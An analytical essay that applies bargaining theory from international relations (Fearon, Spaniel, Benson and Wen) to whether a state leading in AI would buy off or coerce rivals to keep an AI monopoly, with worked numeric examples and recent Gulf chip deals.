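# Paying Off or Using Force Against Rival AI Developers

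## The choice between paying and fighting

A state has a monopoly on advanced artificial intelligence (AI) when it alone has the most capable systems and can keep others from getting them. No state has one today. A state that leads in AI and wants a monopoly must stop its rivals from building comparable systems, either by paying them or by using force. Two bodies of research are relevant to that choice. AI researchers have studied how much power a lead in AI would bring, and scholars of international relations have long studied why states go to war when a settlement would leave both sides better off.

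The leading state here is the one that is ahead in advanced AI and considering a monopoly. A rival is another state that could build comparable AI, or a developer under such a state's protection. Companies currently build most advanced AI, but Patell and Guest (2026) give three reasons in *Demonstrating Restraint* to focus on states: a government can buy strategic capabilities from independent companies, it may draw closer to them over time, and foreign governments may assume a close tie whether or not one exists. Chinese military researchers, for example, treated the abilities of Google DeepMind, whose AlphaGo program reached superhuman strength at the game of Go, as an extension of American state power.

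### Payment, force and the cases between

A buy-off gives a rival money, access, security or a share of later gains in return for stopping or limiting its AI development. Military consolidation secures the monopoly by force or the threat of force, ranging from the sabotage of a single data centre to open war.

Many real cases would fall between paying and fighting. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) mentions two from American history. The United States bought the Louisiana territory from France, and military threats in the US Senate apparently made Napoleon more willing to sell. In 1898 President McKinley looked into buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war over it. Similarly, a state leading in AI could offer a rival access to its models while threatening the rival's data centres if it refuses. It could also pay the rival to cap the size of the systems it trains, rather than to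 stop entirely. Or it could sabotage the rival first and make its offer once the rival is weaker.

The leading state can also do neither. Patell and Guest call it restraint when a state decides not to threaten the survival of other states, even if its AI would make that easy. They also mention the options of deliberately keeping AI capabilities balanced between countries and of not developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. So a buy-off has to be better for the leading state than both war and leaving its rivals alone.

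### How a lead could become a monopoly

A lead in a technology does not usually let a state shut others out of it. In 2011 Shulman and Armstrong explained why AI might be different. They worried about the speed of research rather than AI weapons as such, because a state that lags slightly in drones can still deter or defend with older weapons, including nuclear ones. Once AI systems can replace humans in nearly every field, including AI research, each generation of systems helps design the next, and progress may accelerate sharply. Following earlier writers, they called this an intelligence explosion.

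In Shulman and Armstrong's scenario, a government sets up a large secret project, gains a few months or years of sole access to advanced AI, and uses it to start an intelligence explosion. Its rivals are still only months behind, but their technology may be many generations behind until they start intelligence explosions of their own. Shulman and Armstrong argued that a gap that wide is much more likely than a one-generation advantage to let the leading state safely disarm nuclear-armed rivals.

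Suppose a generation of military technology normally takes a year to develop, and AI makes research twelve times faster. A six-month lead would then amount to six generations instead of half a generation.

As evidence that leads of this length occur, Shulman and Armstrong cited the first five nuclear powers, which tested their first bombs in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964, three to eight years apart. If AI sped up progress greatly, gaps like these would let the leading state make its monopoly permanent, while spending far less money and losing far fewer lives than the United States would have in keeping its nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949. Soviet spies in the American bomb project helped bring about the 1949 test, they warned, so a monopoly needs secrecy as well as speed.

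Secrecy may be the harder part. The AI policy researcher Miles Brundage argues in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that the leading companies are far from ready to stop capable states from stealing their systems. He therefore expects other states to stay close behind by default, limited mainly by computing power. The acceleration itself is also in doubt. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), a paper sceptical of the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI at human level across most cognitive tasks), identifies a key uncertainty about whether each improvement in algorithms makes the next one larger or smaller. If the gains shrink, a lead stays about the same length.

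Rivals can also act together. The essay *On the Baker-Anthropic Conversation, Power Acquisition and Escape Velocity* argues that one actor becomes dominant if its power passes a self-sustaining threshold before the others can recognise the threat, coordinate and respond. Napoleonic France and Nazi Germany did well while they moved faster than their opponents could unite, and failed once they slowed. On this view, a ten-year transition to superintelligence would be much less likely than a sudden one to leave one state dominant.

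The main rivals in late 2026 are the United States and China. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites President Trump's claim in September that the United States is ahead of China and everyone else. It adds that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, and that an American win is not guaranteed if a race does start. In February, Patell and Guest saw some chance that the United States would reach powerful AI well before other countries, because it has several advantages in development and a small early lead might compound. Rendall and colleagues describe existing assessments of AI capability as imprecise and often wrong, so it would be rash to express any lead in months. The same weakness also matters when the two sides try to bargain.

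### Whether a decisive advantage is possible

A monopoly would be worth most if it brought a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough superiority for a state to get its way against all others and keep that position. Analysts disagree about whether AI can bring this, mostly because of nuclear weapons. The leading state would have to reduce the expected harm from nuclear retaliation to a level it could tolerate. Patell and Guest think it "not at all clear" that this can happen, since many demanding technical conditions would have to hold at once.

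A formula in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a game-theoretic paper on the race to AGI, makes the difficulty concrete. Let π be the probability that a nuclear first strike destroys the other side's arsenal before it can retaliate, D the destruction that retaliation would cause, and I a cost that the attacker bears in either case. A strike pays only if the prize is worth more than

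V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

With illustrative values of I = 10 and D = 1,000, the prize must exceed 1,020 if the chance of a clean strike is even (π = 0.5). The threshold falls to about 122 at π = 0.9 and about 20 at π = 0.99. The result depends almost entirely on how close to 1 AI could raise π, and on whether the attacker could know that π was that high.

Some writers think AI could bring a state that close. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) collects several of their claims. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, holds that a lead of only months could be decisive, even against nuclear deterrents. Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest that a nation with sole possession of superintelligence might overwhelm others as the conquistadors overwhelmed the Aztecs. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues more narrowly that a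 large AI lead could undermine the near-certainty of retaliation, and notes that military planners have long studied strikes meant to cripple an enemy's nuclear forces. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* goes furthest by assuming that the first state to reach AGI dominates in every domain and that the loser has no credible second strike. Its conclusion that deterrence fails in an AGI race depends on that assumption.

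Fearon takes the opposite view in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues. He argues that AI could cancel nuclear deterrence only through a disarming first strike or a near-perfect defence.

- A disarming strike has to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried stores of weapons at about the same time. Thousands of steps must go right, and nobody can rehearse the whole operation against a real enemy. Even a very capable AI could not reliably estimate its chance of success. The defender can add decoys and cut its command systems off from outside networks.
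- A near-perfect defence has to stop every means of delivery. Missiles can change course unpredictably, and a state that no longer trusted its missiles could smuggle small nuclear devices into the other country or release underwater drones near its ports.

A first strike that destroys only part of a rival's nuclear arsenal is not enough. *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence* argues that even if a strike on Russia or China were 95 per cent effective, the surviving 5 per cent of the arsenal could still impose vast costs on the United States. In an illustrative arsenal of 500 warheads, 25 would survive.

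Fearon uses North Korea as his historical case. Its economy is tiny compared with that of the United States, but its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion, and American superiority has not given Washington any noticeable power to make it give up its weapons. He compares conflict between nuclear powers to an auction in which the side willing to run the higher risk wins, even if it is weaker. If this is right, an economic boom from AI would not let the leading state dictate terms to a nuclear rival on matters the rival considers vital.

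It also matters how far behind the rival is. *Against racing to AGI* grants that very advanced AI might give a decisive advantage over states with today's systems, but doubts that it would over states only slightly behind. Shulman and Armstrong's point about many generations and Fearon's about resilient arsenals partly concern gaps of different sizes. Fearon's case is strong when the leading state has a modest lead, but weaker when the gap is very large and opens quickly, because new launchers and hiding places take time to build. However, several of the countermeasures he lists need no advanced AI, and any new weapon that an AI designs must still go through manufacturing and training before it can disarm anyone. These arguments rest on engineering and history, and no test short of a war could settle them.

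Karl Mueller, another contributor to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, stresses that stability depends on what decision-makers believe about AI. Leaders may act on those beliefs before anyone knows whether they are right. A government that fears a disarming strike may attack first even if such a strike is impossible. A rival's belief that an advantage is coming can affect the choice between paying and fighting as much as the advantage itself.

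### Fearon's bargaining model

Fearon's 1995 article starts from the puzzle of why states fight when war destroys things that both sides value. Whatever division a war produces, both sides would have been better off agreeing to it beforehand. An explanation of war therefore has to show what kept them from a deal that each would have preferred, not just that a state expected to gain by fighting.

Applied to AI, the prize is the monopoly, worth V. The leading state wins a war over it with probability p, and the winner takes the whole prize. War costs the leading state C_L and the rival C_R. The expected value of war is then

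- pV − C_L for the leading state
- (1 − p)V − C_R for the rival

Added together these come to V − (C_L + C_R). The two sides between them lose the combined cost of war, whoever wins.

Suppose V = 200, p = 0.8, C_L = 10 and C_R = 20. These numbers are only illustrative. War is worth 0.8 × 200 − 10 = 150 to the leading state and 0.2 × 200 − 20 = 20 to the rival. Suppose the leading state instead offers to pay the rival to give up its AI programme. The rival gains nothing by fighting if the payment is at least 20. The leading state would pay up to 50, because that leaves it with 150, the same as it expects from war.

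| Outcome | Leading state | Rival | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| War (expected value) | 150 | 20 | 170 |
| Payment of 20 | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Payment of 35 | 165 | 35 | 200 |
| Payment of 50 | 150 | 50 | 200 |

Both sides prefer any payment between 20 and 50 to war, and these payments make up the bargaining range. (At exactly 20 or 50, one side is indifferent, so a real deal would have to fall slightly inside the range.) The range is 30 wide, which equals the combined cost of war that peace saves. How the two sides divide this saving depends on their bargaining skill. If the leading state can make a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, as in one version of Fearon's model, it pays 20 and keeps the whole saving.

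In Fearon's example, two people can agree to split $100, or each can pay $20 to fight for all of it with an even chance of winning. Fighting is worth $30 on average to each of them, so both do better with any split that gives each more than $30.

The result needs three assumptions:

- There is some true probability that one side would win, even if the two sides estimate it differently.
- Neither side likes gambling for its own sake. Each would take half the prize for certain over an even chance of all or nothing.
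- The sides can divide the prize, or make up for an uneven division with money or concessions elsewhere.

Fearon doesn't think any of these is especially strong. He also treats each state as a single actor, which leaves out cases where leaders enjoy the benefits of a war while soldiers and citizens bear the losses. He considers such cases very important in practice.

The payment of 20 in the base example is low only because the rival's one alternative is a war that it would probably lose. Even this buy-off is therefore backed by a threat. A rival that did not believe the threat would compare the offer with what it might gain from its own AI programme, and would ask for more.

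The second concerns C_L, the leading state's cost of war. A cost of 10 fits a war without nuclear retaliation. If the rival could destroy several of the leading state's cities, C_L might be 200, and war would then be worth 160 − 200 = −40. The leading state would rather leave the rival alone than fight, and a rival that knew this would have little reason to sell its programme for 20. People who disagree about nuclear deterrence will therefore also disagree about how much a buyout would cost. A larger prize makes war more attractive, because the gains from victory grow in proportion to V while the costs of war may stay the same.

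### Why such deals fail

If a deal always exists in principle, war needs a further explanation. Fearon finds two explanations fully convincing: private information and commitment problems. He considers a third, prizes that nobody can divide, logically possible but less persuasive.

#### Private information

States know things about their own strength and resolve that others do not. Suppose the leading state in the example still puts its chance of winning at 0.8, but the rival has hidden capabilities and puts its own chance at 0.4 instead of 0.2. The rival now expects war to be worth 0.4 × 200 − 20 = 60, but the leading state will pay no more than 50, so there is no longer a bargaining range. More generally, if r is the rival's estimate of its own chance of winning, no deal satisfies both sides once (p + r − 1)V exceeds C_L + C_R. In this example, that happens when the two sides' estimates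 add up to more than 1.15.

The two sides can agree on the odds of winning and still end up at war. Suppose the leading state does not know whether war would cost the rival 20 or only 5. The rival would accept 20 if its cost is high but refuse anything under 35 if its cost is low. The leading state can offer 35, which the rival would accept in either case, and keep 165. Or it can offer 20, keep 180 if the rival's cost is high, and fight for an expected 150 if it is low. The lower offer is better on average if the leading state thinks the high cost is more likely than not. A rational government could therefore choose an offer that carries up to an even chance of war.

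Fearon argues that the two sides cannot solve this problem simply by telling each other what they know, because each has reasons to mislead. A rival that persuades the leading state that p is 0.7 raises the value of its war option from 20 to 40, and with it the smallest payment it can demand. Since every rival would like to seem strong, words alone are not convincing. In July 1914 the Russian foreign minister warned Germany's ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The German secretary of state had already written that there was bound to be "some blustering in St. Petersburg", and the warning changed little. Actions that require some sacrifice, such as mobilising troops, are more believable, but partly because they raise the risk of war.

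Some facts also lose their value once the other side learns them. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence and a better idea of how well its reformed army would fight. Fearon argues that Japan could not correct the Russian error, because the Russians had no reason to believe Japanese claims and because revealing its plan of attack might have ruined the plan. Similarly, a state that proves it can enter its opponent's networks shows the opponent which vulnerability to fix.

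Private information is a harder problem with AI than it was with most older weapons. Satellites can see a data centre, and its size and power use give a rough idea of the computing inside, but they cannot show how capable an unreleased model is. Sarah Kreps, in her chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, writes that AI, unlike nuclear forces, has no missiles to count, and that the important progress sits in data, private code and closed computing clusters. Rendall and colleagues conclude that two sides might go to war, each believing its chances are good. They add that one side might enter a confrontation without knowing that the other's hackers had already compromised its systems.

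Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* reaches a similar conclusion about conflict between humans and AI systems, because AI capabilities are hard to measure and such a war would be the first of its kind, fought with new weapons. Both points also apply to war between states. When nobody has used a weapon in war, two governments with identical information about it might still interpret that information differently. Fearon would attribute this to the limits of human reasoning, which fall outside his strict account of rational states, but such disagreements may do as much harm as secrecy.

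Uncertainty makes war more likely when it is combined with optimism, but it can also discourage war. Fearon notes in his chapter on AGI that a government that suspects hidden intrusions in its own systems will have less confidence in any complicated operation, and if both sides have this doubt, both may hold back. In the model, the bargaining range widens when each side underrates its own chances.

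Kreps offers an alternative. She argues that the long, unclear period before AGI arrives is the dangerous time, and that faster development in the open could shorten it. Tracking computing power, auditing hardware and recording energy use would let states show what they are doing without full inspection. Brundage objects, in the same volume, that speed leads developers to cut corners on safety. Kreps's argument also assumes a moderate level of openness, with published evaluations and visible amounts of computing. A leading state that wanted a monopoly would have good reason to keep its best models unreleased, which would remove the openness that bargaining depends on.

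#### Indivisible prizes

A monopoly seems indivisible, since two states cannot both hold one. Fearon discusses an older example, the dispute over which prince should take the Spanish throne, which set off the Franco-Prussian War. But he thinks truly indivisible prizes are rare, because states can pay each other, link one issue to another, take turns or draw lots. He notes that Mafia families have apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts without a war. He attributes states' failure to find such compromises mostly to domestic politics.

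The same reasoning applies to AI. One state can hold the most capable systems while others receive money, cheap access to the technology or security guarantees. The guarantees are the hardest of these to provide, because the state that gives them could also break them.

Powell (2006) takes the objection further, arguing that a bargaining range exists even when the prize is indivisible. In the base example, a lottery that gives the monopoly to the leading state with probability 0.8 and to the rival with probability 0.2 is worth 160 to the leading state and 40 to the rival, more than the 150 and 20 they would expect from war. But the loser of the lottery may then prefer to fight, and no court can enforce the result.

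#### Commitment problems

That trouble is a commitment problem, in which a deal that would leave both sides better off fails because one side will later gain by breaking it. A credible commitment is a promise that others believe because, when it falls due, the promiser will still have reason to keep it or will have no means to break it. Commitment problems can arise without private information. Both sides may know the odds, the costs and each other's aims exactly and still find no deal that will last.

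In Fearon's account, this explains preventive war, which a state starts now because it expects the other side to be stronger later. Even if the declining state does not fear an attack, it fears the terms it will have to accept once the other has grown stronger, and no promise made beforehand can rule those terms out. An AI monopoly would be an extreme case of such a shift in power. The most the leading state would pay to avoid a war is (1 − p)V + C_L, which is 50 in the base example and falls towards zero as victory becomes certain and the cost of fighting approaches zero.

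## Paying rivals to stop

A single payment cannot keep a rival out of advanced AI for good, because the rival could take the money and carry on. The deal has to give the rival a continuing reason not to resume. The closest existing theory concerns nuclear weapons. The political scientist William Spaniel studies "butter-for-bombs" agreements, his term for deals in which one state makes concessions to keep another from building the bomb. In *Bargaining over the Bomb*, Spaniel recalls that he set out to prove such deals would fail, since strong states seemed to have no reason to concede anything to weak ones, but changed his mind after working through the mathematics.

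### How a stream of payments can hold

In Fearon's account of preventive war, a shift in power simply arrives. Spaniel (2019), in *The Theory of Butter-for-Bombs Agreements*, makes the shift something that the rising state chooses and pays for. His game has no fixed end, and each round (a year, for example) runs roughly as follows:

1. The leading state offers the rival a share of whatever they are disputing, such as territory or terms of trade.
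2. The rival accepts the offer, goes to war over it, or starts to build the weapon at a cost k.
3. If the rival builds, the leading state sees this and either attacks before the weapon is ready or lets the rival finish.
4. If the rival accepts, both states face the same choices next year. If it finishes the weapon, it can insist on a larger share in every later year.

Suppose the disputed benefits are worth 100 a year. An unarmed rival gets 20 a year, which is what it could expect from war, and an armed one would get 50. Building takes a year and costs 90, and both states value a payment next year at 90 per cent of the same payment today. (All the numbers in this section are illustrations, not estimates.)

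If the rival receives x every year for ever, the stream is worth 10x today. If it builds, it gets x this year and 50 in every later year, which is worth 450 today, and it pays 90. It prefers to leave the weapon unbuilt when

10x ≥ x + 450 − 90

or when x is at least 40. The leading state therefore offers 40 and keeps 60 a year, worth 600 in total. Had it offered only 20, it would have kept 80 this year and 50 a year once the rival was armed, worth 530.

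Both states gain because nobody spends the 90. The rival gets more than it would without a programme to threaten with, and the leading state gives up less than an armed rival would demand. Duck of Minerva's *Explaining Butter for Bombs Agreements* (2012), a blog post about an early version of the model, describes the exchange as one that each side renews every year. No court has to enforce the deal, because the rival builds if the leading state stops paying, and a rival that builds bears the cost and loses the payments for holding back.

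### When the leading state has to pay

A rival might also stay out without any payment. Spaniel distinguishes three cases:

- **The threat of war is enough.** If the leading state would rather attack than let the rival finish, the rival does not build, and the leading state offers nothing extra. In the example, this happens when war is worth more than 530 to the leading state.
- **Building costs too much.** The payment needed is 50 − k/9, which falls to 20 when k reaches 270. Above that, the rival would not build even if the leading state ignored it. The same is true if the weapon would improve the rival's terms only slightly.
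- **The rival would build unless paid.** War is unattractive to the leading state and building is affordable to the rival, so the leading state makes concessions at once, in line with the value of the programme.

| Cost of building | Would the leading state attack? | What happens | Rival's yearly share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | Yes | The rival is deterred | 20 |
| 300 | No | The rival has no reason to build | 20 |
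| 90 | No | The leading state buys the rival off | 40 |
| 20 | No | The rival builds | 20, then 50 |

The last row reflects a limit that Duck of Minerva points out. When building the weapon costs very little, the rival can demand nearly everything the weapon would bring, so the leading state no longer wants to pay. At a cost of 20, the leading state would have to offer about 48 a year. It does better by keeping 80 this year and accepting an armed rival afterwards.

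A rising state can therefore gain when its own programme becomes more expensive, as Spaniel stressed in an early summary of his book. At a cost of 20, the rival builds and ends up with 450, while the leading state gets 530. If export controls raise the cost to 36, the leading state prefers to pay the rival 46 a year, which gives the rival 460 and itself 540. Controls on AI chips could in principle work the same way, by making a rival's programme expensive enough to be worth buying out. They could also raise the cost so high that the leading state no longer needs to offer anything, which would be much worse for the rival.

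### Spaniel's evidence

If the ability to build a nuclear weapon brings concessions, states close to having one should get their way more often. Spaniel tests this with militarised disputes, in which one state threatens or uses force against another. He measures whether the target reciprocates, that is, responds with military action of its own. A target that gives way does not reciprocate, so targets should reciprocate less often against states with greater nuclear proficiency.

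Proficiency is hard to measure directly. In *Introducing ν-CLEAR*, Smith and Spaniel (2020) estimate it from visible signs, such as whether a state possesses uranium, using a statistical method that gives some signs more weight than others. School examiners use similar methods to infer a pupil's ability from answers to questions of different difficulty. Smith and Spaniel's dataset has 8,086 entries, each for one country in one year.

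Spaniel presents his regressions as evidence of the power of nuclear proficiency. They can only indirectly support the idea of a buy-off, because giving way in a crisis is different from paying a state not to build a weapon. Proficient states also tend to be rich and well armed, which could make their opponents back down anyway, and a regression can only partly separate these influences.

Spaniel's *Do Nuclear Agreements Work?* (2019) also claims that more than five times as many states could develop nuclear weapons as have done so, and that agreements explain the difference. The claim about agreements seems too strong. In two of Spaniel's three cases, the rival stays unarmed without being paid, so the number of states that abstain doesn't show how many abstained because they were paid. Duck of Minerva, which is sympathetic to the theory, does not treat these agreements as the main reason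 so few states have the bomb.

### When the threat of war comes later

The deal depends on the leading state having the same reason to pay next year as it has today. Spaniel's *Arms Treaties and the Changing Credibility of Preventive War* (2019) finds that the two states can reach a settlement if preventive war is never an option, but not if it lacks credibility now and will gain it later. In the second case, the settlement fails because the rival has a limited time to build safely and expects the concessions to end when that time runs out.

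In the example, suppose the leading state cannot attack this year but will be able to from next year. A rival that waits can expect only 20 a year from then on, worth 180 today, while building now would give it an expected 450 − 90 = 360. Even if the leading state paid it the whole 100 this year, the rival would take the payment and still build.

A large lump sum would not easily fix this. If the leading state pays while the rival can still build, the rival can keep the money and build anyway. If the leading state waits until the rival can no longer build, it has no reason to pay. Instalments and escrow are meant to avoid both problems.

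Spaniel uses the result to explain why the Soviet Union built an atomic bomb by 1949. The United States was too exhausted after the Second World War to credibly threaten a preventive war, but Soviet leaders worried that this would change, so they built the bomb while they could.

A race for advanced AI could have the same structure. The threat of nuclear retaliation strongly discourages preventive war against a nuclear power today. If a rival expects the leading state's AI to make its nuclear-armed submarines easy to find within a few years, it should distrust any offer that requires it to stop now. A leading state that publicly predicts a decisive advantage would therefore make its rival less likely to accept payment to stop.

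If Fearon is right that nuclear deterrence would survive advanced AI, a lasting deal should be possible. But the rival has to believe that deterrence will survive, and its government may not want to risk the country's security on that belief. The rival also has to consider attacks short of war. Sabotaging a data centre is a less dangerous way to stop a programme than invading, so the leading state could credibly threaten sabotage much sooner.

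### What changes with AI

A nuclear weapons programme is mostly an expense, so a deal to abandon one leaves savings for the two states to divide. AI development also brings in income, because the systems that matter to an army can also write software, run factories and help scientists.

Suppose the rival's AI programme would earn it 25 a year from next year, in addition to its gains in the dispute. The rival would now need at least 65 a year to give the programme up. That would leave the leading state with only 35, less than it would get by letting the rival build, so no cash deal works. But if the leading state also gives the rival access to AI services worth 20 a year, the cash needed falls to 45. The leading state then does slightly better than it would by letting the rival build, as long as the access costs it less than 2 a year to supply. A buy-off in AI would probably have to include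 some of the technology itself, unless the leading state valued the monopoly enough to replace the rival's lost income with cash.

Progress in AI is also hard to observe. Spaniel's basic model assumes that the leading state can see a weapon being built. *A Bargaining Model of Nuclear Weapons Development and Disarmament* (Benson and Wen, 2010) drops that assumption. In this model, a government does not know whether a potential nuclear state has armed, or how much it wants to. A "motivated" state values the weapon highly and would be dangerous with it, while a "normal" one gains little from it. The government can attack or offer a payment in return for verifiable disarmament.

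Benson and Wen find three outcomes in which everyone acts predictably. In the first, neither type of state arms, because the weapon is worth less than it costs. In the second, only the motivated type arms, and the government lets it because the danger is too small to justify an attack. In the third, both types arm and the government attacks, because the danger is large and buying disarmament would cost at least as much as war. None of these outcomes includes a payment. If the other state knew a payment was coming, it would claim the money without arming, and a government that expected this would offer nothing. Payments appear only when the state's behaviour is unpredictable and the government has to guess.

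Suppose the leading state does not know whether a rival's nuclear programme would cost 90 or 180. It would have to pay the rival 40 a year to give up the cheaper programme, but only 30 to give up the more expensive one. If it thinks the chance of the more expensive programme is above about 44 per cent, it does better on average by offering 30 and accepting the risk that the rival builds. Guessing wrong could do more harm with AI, because the leading state might not notice for some time that the rival had refused.

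Finally, an AI programme can restart from copied models. A rival that shuts down a training project can keep the finished model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, on a few storage drives, whereas a dismantled uranium plant has to be rebuilt. If this lowers the cost of restarting from 90 to 18, the payment needed rises to 48 a year, and in the example the leading state would rather let the rival build than pay. A saved copy also protects the rival if the leading state stops paying, but that protection weakens over time if the leading state keeps improving its own systems. The rival would therefore want to keep its chips and researchers as well, which the leading state would most want it to give up.

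### What to pay with

Benson and Wen list security assurances, normal diplomatic relations, peaceful nuclear technology and money as possible incentives for disarmament. An AI deal could also offer chips, access to models and ownership shares. These differ in how much they help the rival's own programme and how easily the leading state can take them back.

| Payment | Could it help the rival build its own AI? | Can the leading state withdraw it? |
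|---|---|---|
| Money | Yes, by paying for chips and researchers | Future payments only |
| Chips | Yes, directly | Not easily after delivery |
| Access to models | Somewhat, since the rival can train on their answers | Yes, at any time |
| Security guarantee | No | Yes, by breaking it |
| Ownership shares | Indirectly, through the income | Yes, by freezing or seizing them |

Money is the easiest form of payment to divide, and a rival can spend it on whatever it values most. Its main weakness is that the rival may spend it on AI. A leading state could instead provide food, medicine or debt relief, which are harder to divert, but even these free up money in the rival's budget.

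Chips are a poor way to pay a rival to stop completely, because they are the main thing it needs to continue. They make more sense in a deal that limits their use, such as one that allows the rival to run existing models but not to train larger ones. New generations of chips soon outperform old ones, so the rival would depend on further deliveries, which could serve as the continuing payment in Spaniel's model.

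Access to the leading state's models would replace much of the income that the rival gives up, and the leading state could provide that access without handing over the weights. But accepting would be a serious risk for the rival, because once its hospitals, banks and ministries ran on foreign AI, the leading state could threaten to cut off access during an unrelated dispute. The rival could reduce that risk by keeping a weaker domestic system as a backup, but this would also preserve part of its AI programme.

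A rival may want a security guarantee most, though the leading state could break it. Ownership shares address uncertainty about how valuable the monopoly will be. A fixed payment of 20 looks reasonable if the gains are 200 but insulting if they are 2,000, whereas a 10 per cent share pays 20 in the first case and 200 in the second. However, the shares are only as secure as the legal system that protects them, which would probably be the leading state's own.

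A mixture of money, access to models and shares is likely to work better than any one of them alone. Money can cover the first years, access to models can replace lost income, and shares can cover the later years, which are harder to predict. The mixture still cannot protect the rival if a leading state later decides to stop providing all three.

### Would payment encourage more programmes?

If the leading state pays rivals to stop, other states may start AI programmes in order to be paid. Nuclear history provides some evidence of this. According to Volpe (2018), the US intelligence community observed in 1975 that several allies had tried to get concessions from Washington by threatening to acquire nuclear weapons. Australia, West Germany, Italy and South Korea demanded more military help and firmer defence commitments, and Japan bargained for the return of Okinawa.

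Benson and Wen find that arming with certainty just to extract a payment is not an equilibrium strategy. In Spaniel's model, a state gets nothing extra if its programme is too expensive to be a real threat. The leading state can ignore a government that announces an AI project without the chips, electricity and researchers to carry it out. A state that exaggerates also creates a problem for itself, because its promise to stop becomes less believable the harder it pushes towards the weapon.

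But Benson and Wen rule out only the predictable version of this strategy, so a state that acts unpredictably may still get paid. Cost is also less of a deterrent with AI, because a programme that earns money is worth starting even if no one pays the state to stop.

The leading state could respond by rewarding restraint before a programme exists. If a country that never trained a large model gets the same access to AI services as one that stopped halfway, starting a programme brings no extra reward. The nuclear non-proliferation regime has partly worked this way. States that found it easy to comply joined on the treaty's general terms, and some that found it harder received additional deals. Rewarding every country that refrains would cost more at first, because many of them had no intention of competing. The extra cost might be tolerable for AI services, since serving one more user with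 an existing model is much cheaper than building a new one.

### Can one rival hold out for more?

Paying rivals to stop is harder when there are several, because any one of them may be able to break the leading state's monopoly by continuing. Each can then demand far more than the minimum it would otherwise accept to stop.

Suppose a monopoly would be worth 100 more to the leading state than leaving its rivals alone, but only if all three rivals stop. Each rival would accept 20 to stop, so the leading state could pay 60 in total and still gain 40. But once two rivals have signed for 20 each, the third knows that the leading state would pay it up to 60, so each rival wants to sign last. If each holds out for 40, the total is 120, which is more than the monopoly is worth, and the plan fails even though every rival would have accepted 20.

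The leading state could make every payment conditional on all three rivals signing. It would then lose nothing if one refused, but the last rival to sign would still be in a strong bargaining position. A promise of equal terms would help more. If any increase for one rival has to go to all three, a demand for 40 costs the leading state 120, and it can truthfully say that it cannot afford more than about 33 each. This works only if the rivals can see one another's terms and believe there are no side deals.

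It can also reduce the number of rivals that matter. Few countries make advanced chips, so a state that depends on imported ones may be unable to continue once its suppliers have joined the agreement. A small programme that falls steadily behind might not threaten the monopoly, and the leading state could leave it alone. Published model weights are harder to deal with because anyone who has downloaded them can keep using and modifying them, and there is no single owner to pay.

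The hold-out problem is worst when several rivals are at a similar level. If the main rivals are the United States and China, a small state holding out matters less. China would be in the strongest position to hold out, and a deal without China would not give the United States a monopoly.

### Aschenbrenner's offer

Leopold Aschenbrenner made one of the best-known proposals for a buy-off in his 2024 essay series, Situational Awareness. He argued that the United States should first build a lead of perhaps two years over its adversaries. Once it was clear that the United States would win decisively, it should offer China and others a deal. They would accept common safety rules and limits on the spread of superintelligence. In return, the United States would share the peaceful benefits of the technology and promise not to interfere in their affairs.

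He expected adversaries to accept because they would know they could not win. The deal would also give them an alternative to a last attempt at sabotage. His precedent was the nuclear non-proliferation regime, in which the United States offered help with peaceful nuclear technology and backed the arrangement with military power.

Aschenbrenner considered an early treaty very unstable because, if a lead of months could be decisive, either side could gain enormously by starting a secret crash programme. He thought a rival that broke the agreement would have much less chance of catching up if the leader were two years ahead.

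That solves the problem of the rival's promise but makes the American promise harder to believe. By the time it made the offer, the United States would have little to fear from breaking its word. A Chinese government that shared his view that superintelligence can defeat nuclear deterrents would see an opponent that cannot safely attack today, expects to be able to later, and plans to make its offer in between. In Spaniel's model, a rival in that position chooses to build.

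Aschenbrenner could reply that China would have no better choice by then, since continuing a race it had already lost would gain it nothing. This is plausible once the result is beyond doubt to both Beijing and Washington, but the two governments may read the evidence differently. China would also have several years' warning of such an offer. It could use that time to steal the leading models, which Situational Awareness considers easy with current security, or to disable American data centres while it still could.

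An earlier offer would cost more and be more believable, because China would still have leverage if the United States broke its promise. Waiting lowers the price mainly because China loses that leverage.

### Existing deals over chips

No government has yet paid another to give up advanced AI, but several deals since 2024 have used some of the same kinds of payment for smaller aims.

In April 2024 Microsoft agreed to invest $1.5 billion in G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi with close ties to the government of the United Arab Emirates. G42 would run its applications on Microsoft's cloud, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined its board. The companies gave security assurances that they had worked out with the American and Emirati governments. Under pressure from Washington, G42 had already been selling its Chinese investments and had promised to remove equipment made by the Chinese company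 Huawei.

This deal has several features of a buy-off. G42 received money and a route to advanced American technology, and it gave up its Chinese suppliers, which the United States had objected to. But G42 remained free to develop AI. The ownership share also went to the paying side, as Microsoft gained a stake in G42 and influence over it, while G42 got no claim on American profits.

The deals with Gulf states then grew considerably. In May 2025 the United States and the Emirates announced plans for a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, and the Emirates pledged to finance data centres at least as large in the United States. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department authorised G42 and the Saudi company Humain each to buy chips equivalent to up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 processors, subject to security and reporting requirements.

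These agreements increase the amount of AI computing in the Gulf. They are closer to rewards for siding with the United States than to rewards for stopping AI development. They resemble Spaniel's model in one respect, because buyers need new licences to get more chips and so have a continuing reason to keep to the conditions. The United States can use that dependence to keep the most sensitive chips away from China, but a Gulf state with enough chips could eventually become a rival itself.

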